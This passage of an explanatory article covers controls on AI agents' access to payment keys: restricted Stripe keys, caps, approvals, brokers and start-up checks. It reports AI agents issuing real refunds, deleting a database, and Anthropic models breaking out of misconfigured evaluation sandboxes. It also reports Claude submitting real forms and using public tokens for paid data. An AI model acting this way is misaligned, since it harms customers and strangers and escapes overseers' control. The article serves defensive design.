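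According to Stripe's *Why does my API key have limited access?*, Stripe also automatically limits a secret key that hasn't been used for manual payouts, transfers or changes to payout destinations in 180 days, so that it can no longer do those things. This could prevent a thief from redirecting the shop's money to another bank account. It would not have affected the engineer's agent, since charges and refunds continue to work.

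Restricted keys can also have an expiry date. If an engineer sets a key to expire at the end of the week, someone who finds it in setup notes two years later can't use it. Until it expires, an agent can do as much damage with it as with a permanent key.

### The 200 charges with a limit

Suppose again that the shop's tests make 200 charges of $50 and then refund them, which cost the shop $350 in fees with an unrestricted key. If the key is read-only, Stripe refuses all 200 charges. The shop pays no fees, but it doesn't find out whether its billing works.

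A $500 cap lets some of the charges through:

```
charges allowed  = $500 / $50   =  10
charges refused  = 200 − 10     =  190
fees             = 10 × $1.75   =  $17.50
```

The result depends on what the cap counts. If it counts charges minus refunds, and the tests refund each charge before making the next, the total never rises above $50. All 200 charges then go through, and the shop loses the full $350.

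Refunds also need a cap. In the other example, the agent refunded 200 genuine sales of $50, and a cap that counts only charges would let it return all $10,000. Separate caps on charges and refunds work better than one $500 cap on both, because the first ten charges would use up the shared cap. The refunds would then fail, leaving ten customers out of pocket until somebody at the shop noticed.

| Limit | 200 test charges, then refunds | 200 refunds of genuine sales |
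|---|---|---|
| None | Shop loses $350 in fees | Shop returns $10,000 |
| Read-only key | Stripe refuses every charge | Stripe refuses every refund |
| $500 on charges only | 10 charges and 10 refunds; shop loses $17.50 | Shop returns $10,000 |
| $500 on charges and refunds together | 10 charges, no refunds; customers are owed $500 | Shop returns $500 |
| $500 on charges, another $500 on refunds | 10 charges and 10 refunds; shop loses $17.50 | Shop returns $500 |

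The shop would probably have to build a spending cap itself, and could put it in its `charge_customer` tool. Stripe's August 2026 notice lists IP allowlists, expiry and scheduled rotation as extra controls for restricted keys, but not a spending cap. The amount of a card charge is known in advance, so the cap can be exact, unlike a cap on a cloud bill. But the tool has to record each amount before it sends the charge. If 20 tests run at once and each checks the total before any of them has updated it, all 20 charges could go ahead.

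A cap in the tool also won't stop an agent that has a command line and can read the key, because the agent can send charges to Stripe directly.

### Asking a person first

Human approval can supply information the service lacks, because someone at the shop may know that a refund belongs to a test. Stripe has an approval step of this kind for keys tagged as belonging to an agent. A delay before deletion, like Railway's, gives the account holder a similar chance to step in.

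Approval is least likely to catch the mistake that caused the shop's accident. An engineer who thinks she is working in Stripe's sandbox expects to see refunds and will approve them because she believes no money will move. The approval message should therefore show that the payment is live and name the customer who will receive the money.

Reviewing 200 refunds at 30 seconds each would take an hour and 40 minutes, and few people would still be reading carefully by the end. A single request for the $10,000 total would be quicker to review and much harder to approve without thinking.

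### Controls that the shop can add itself

If a service doesn't offer better credentials, one option for the account holder is a secret broker, a program outside the test environment that holds the keys. The agent sends the broker a request without a key. The broker checks the request against the shop's rules, adds a key, forwards the request and returns the reply.

Because the shop runs the broker, the broker can also tell test machines from production ones. It can add a test key to every request from a test machine, even if the agent asks for a live charge. Stripe uses only the key to tell test requests from live ones, so it then treats these requests as tests.

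A broker that adds a live key to every request it receives is much less useful, because the agent can still refund every sale even though it can't read or leak the key. Ordinary credential stores have the same weakness. Stripe recommends logging in to its command-line tool through a browser. The tool then saves the credentials in the operating system's secure store where possible, which keeps them out of files an agent might read. But an agent that can run commands can run Stripe's tool, which will use the stored login.

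The cheapest control is a start-up check like the one Romain's company added, which takes only a few lines of code.

The published check looks only for keys that begin with `sk_live_`. Restricted live keys begin with `rk_live_`, so a company that followed Stripe's advice and switched to restricted keys would no longer be protected. A better check would accept only the two test prefixes, `sk_test_` and `rk_test_`. Even that would cover only the key the software loads at start-up, so an agent that later finds a live key in a log could still use it. The check also may not run on an engineer's laptop, where the setting that identifies a test system is usually missing.

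Blocking outgoing traffic helps in those cases, because a key is useless to an agent that can't reach the service. For a test that needs Stripe, the shop could combine the block with a broker. The container could reach only the broker, and the broker would have only test keys for the container's requests.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic adopted several of these controls after its models broke into real systems during evaluations. In its report of 31 August 2026, Anthropic said it had relied mostly on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones while it added more layers.

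Anthropic's new rules for outside evaluators require a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's own API, and that API's keys should stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators should verify this set-up before every evaluation. They should also have the model look for ways out of the sandbox under close supervision, and confirm that the task is solvable. If an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with the evaluator to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope.

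Anthropic also built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's new monitoring alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Thirty minutes may be enough to interrupt a long hacking attempt, but it is far too slow for a live key, given that the PocketOS agent deleted a database in nine seconds.

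A search of Anthropic's recent internal evaluations found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though none led to a break-in outside. Separately, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of security work that began in April.

The earlier restriction on live internet access was too narrow, applying only to cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. In October, after finding that Claude had submitted real forms and used public tokens to get paid data, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Search Engine Journal reports that the suspension will last until Anthropic confirms that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour, and that Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

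In Anthropic's tests, its detection and blocking tools stopped all the cases it had reported, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is one of the few measured results for this kind of control. But the tests used cases Anthropic already knew about, so they don't show how many new ones the tools would miss or how often the tools would block harmless actions.

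The suspension makes some evaluations less realistic. Developers usually run public benchmarks for web search on the live internet, and Anthropic has dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. A score from a saved copy of the web may not be comparable with another company's score from the live web. Copies can also become unavailable during a test. In one of the October cases, a research model submitted a real government form because its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.

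Models may also behave more carefully on a copied website if they recognise it as a test. Neither press account gives a figure for how much the suspension has changed Anthropic's results. For now, the loss of realism seems worth accepting, since the people who received Claude's forms hadn't agreed to take part in a test.

### Cost, breakage and tests that need the real service

Some of these protections take little work. The shop may have only one engineer, but she doesn't need to copy Anthropic, which moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. A test key alone would have prevented her accident, and adding a restricted key and a start-up check might take an afternoon. DPoP and workload identity take much more work and make more sense for companies with many machines.

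A better reason to hesitate is that a payment key with too few permissions can stop real sales. Stripe suggests switching gradually. The account holder checks the old key's request logs, gives a restricted test key the permissions those requests needed, and fixes any errors in a sandbox before creating the live version. The old key can stay active for up to seven days after the switch in case something goes wrong. This will catch most problems, but it may miss a report that runs once a year and doesn't appear in recent logs.

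Adoption is slow partly because some designs need both sides to change. The shop can't use DPoP unless its processor supports it, and the processor has little reason to add it until enough customers ask. The Stripe and AWS guides recommend their controls but give no figures for how many customers use them or how many accidents they have prevented, so the case for most of these designs depends on how they work, not on measured results. The lack of measurements hardly weakens the case for a read-only key, since Stripe refuses the charge however anyone behaves, but it matters much more for human approval, because nobody can tell from the design how carefully people will read.

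The hardest objection is that some tests need the real service. Stripe's sandbox doesn't reproduce everything, and a company may reasonably want to check that a real card works before it opens to customers. Stripe's agreement prohibits testing with real payment details, which rules out charging an employee's card $1 in live mode. The company could instead test everything it can in the sandbox and have someone watch the first few real sales, with separate low caps on charges and refunds. The agent would then be doing real work for customers who had agreed to pay, and the company should treat the agent's mistakes as real.
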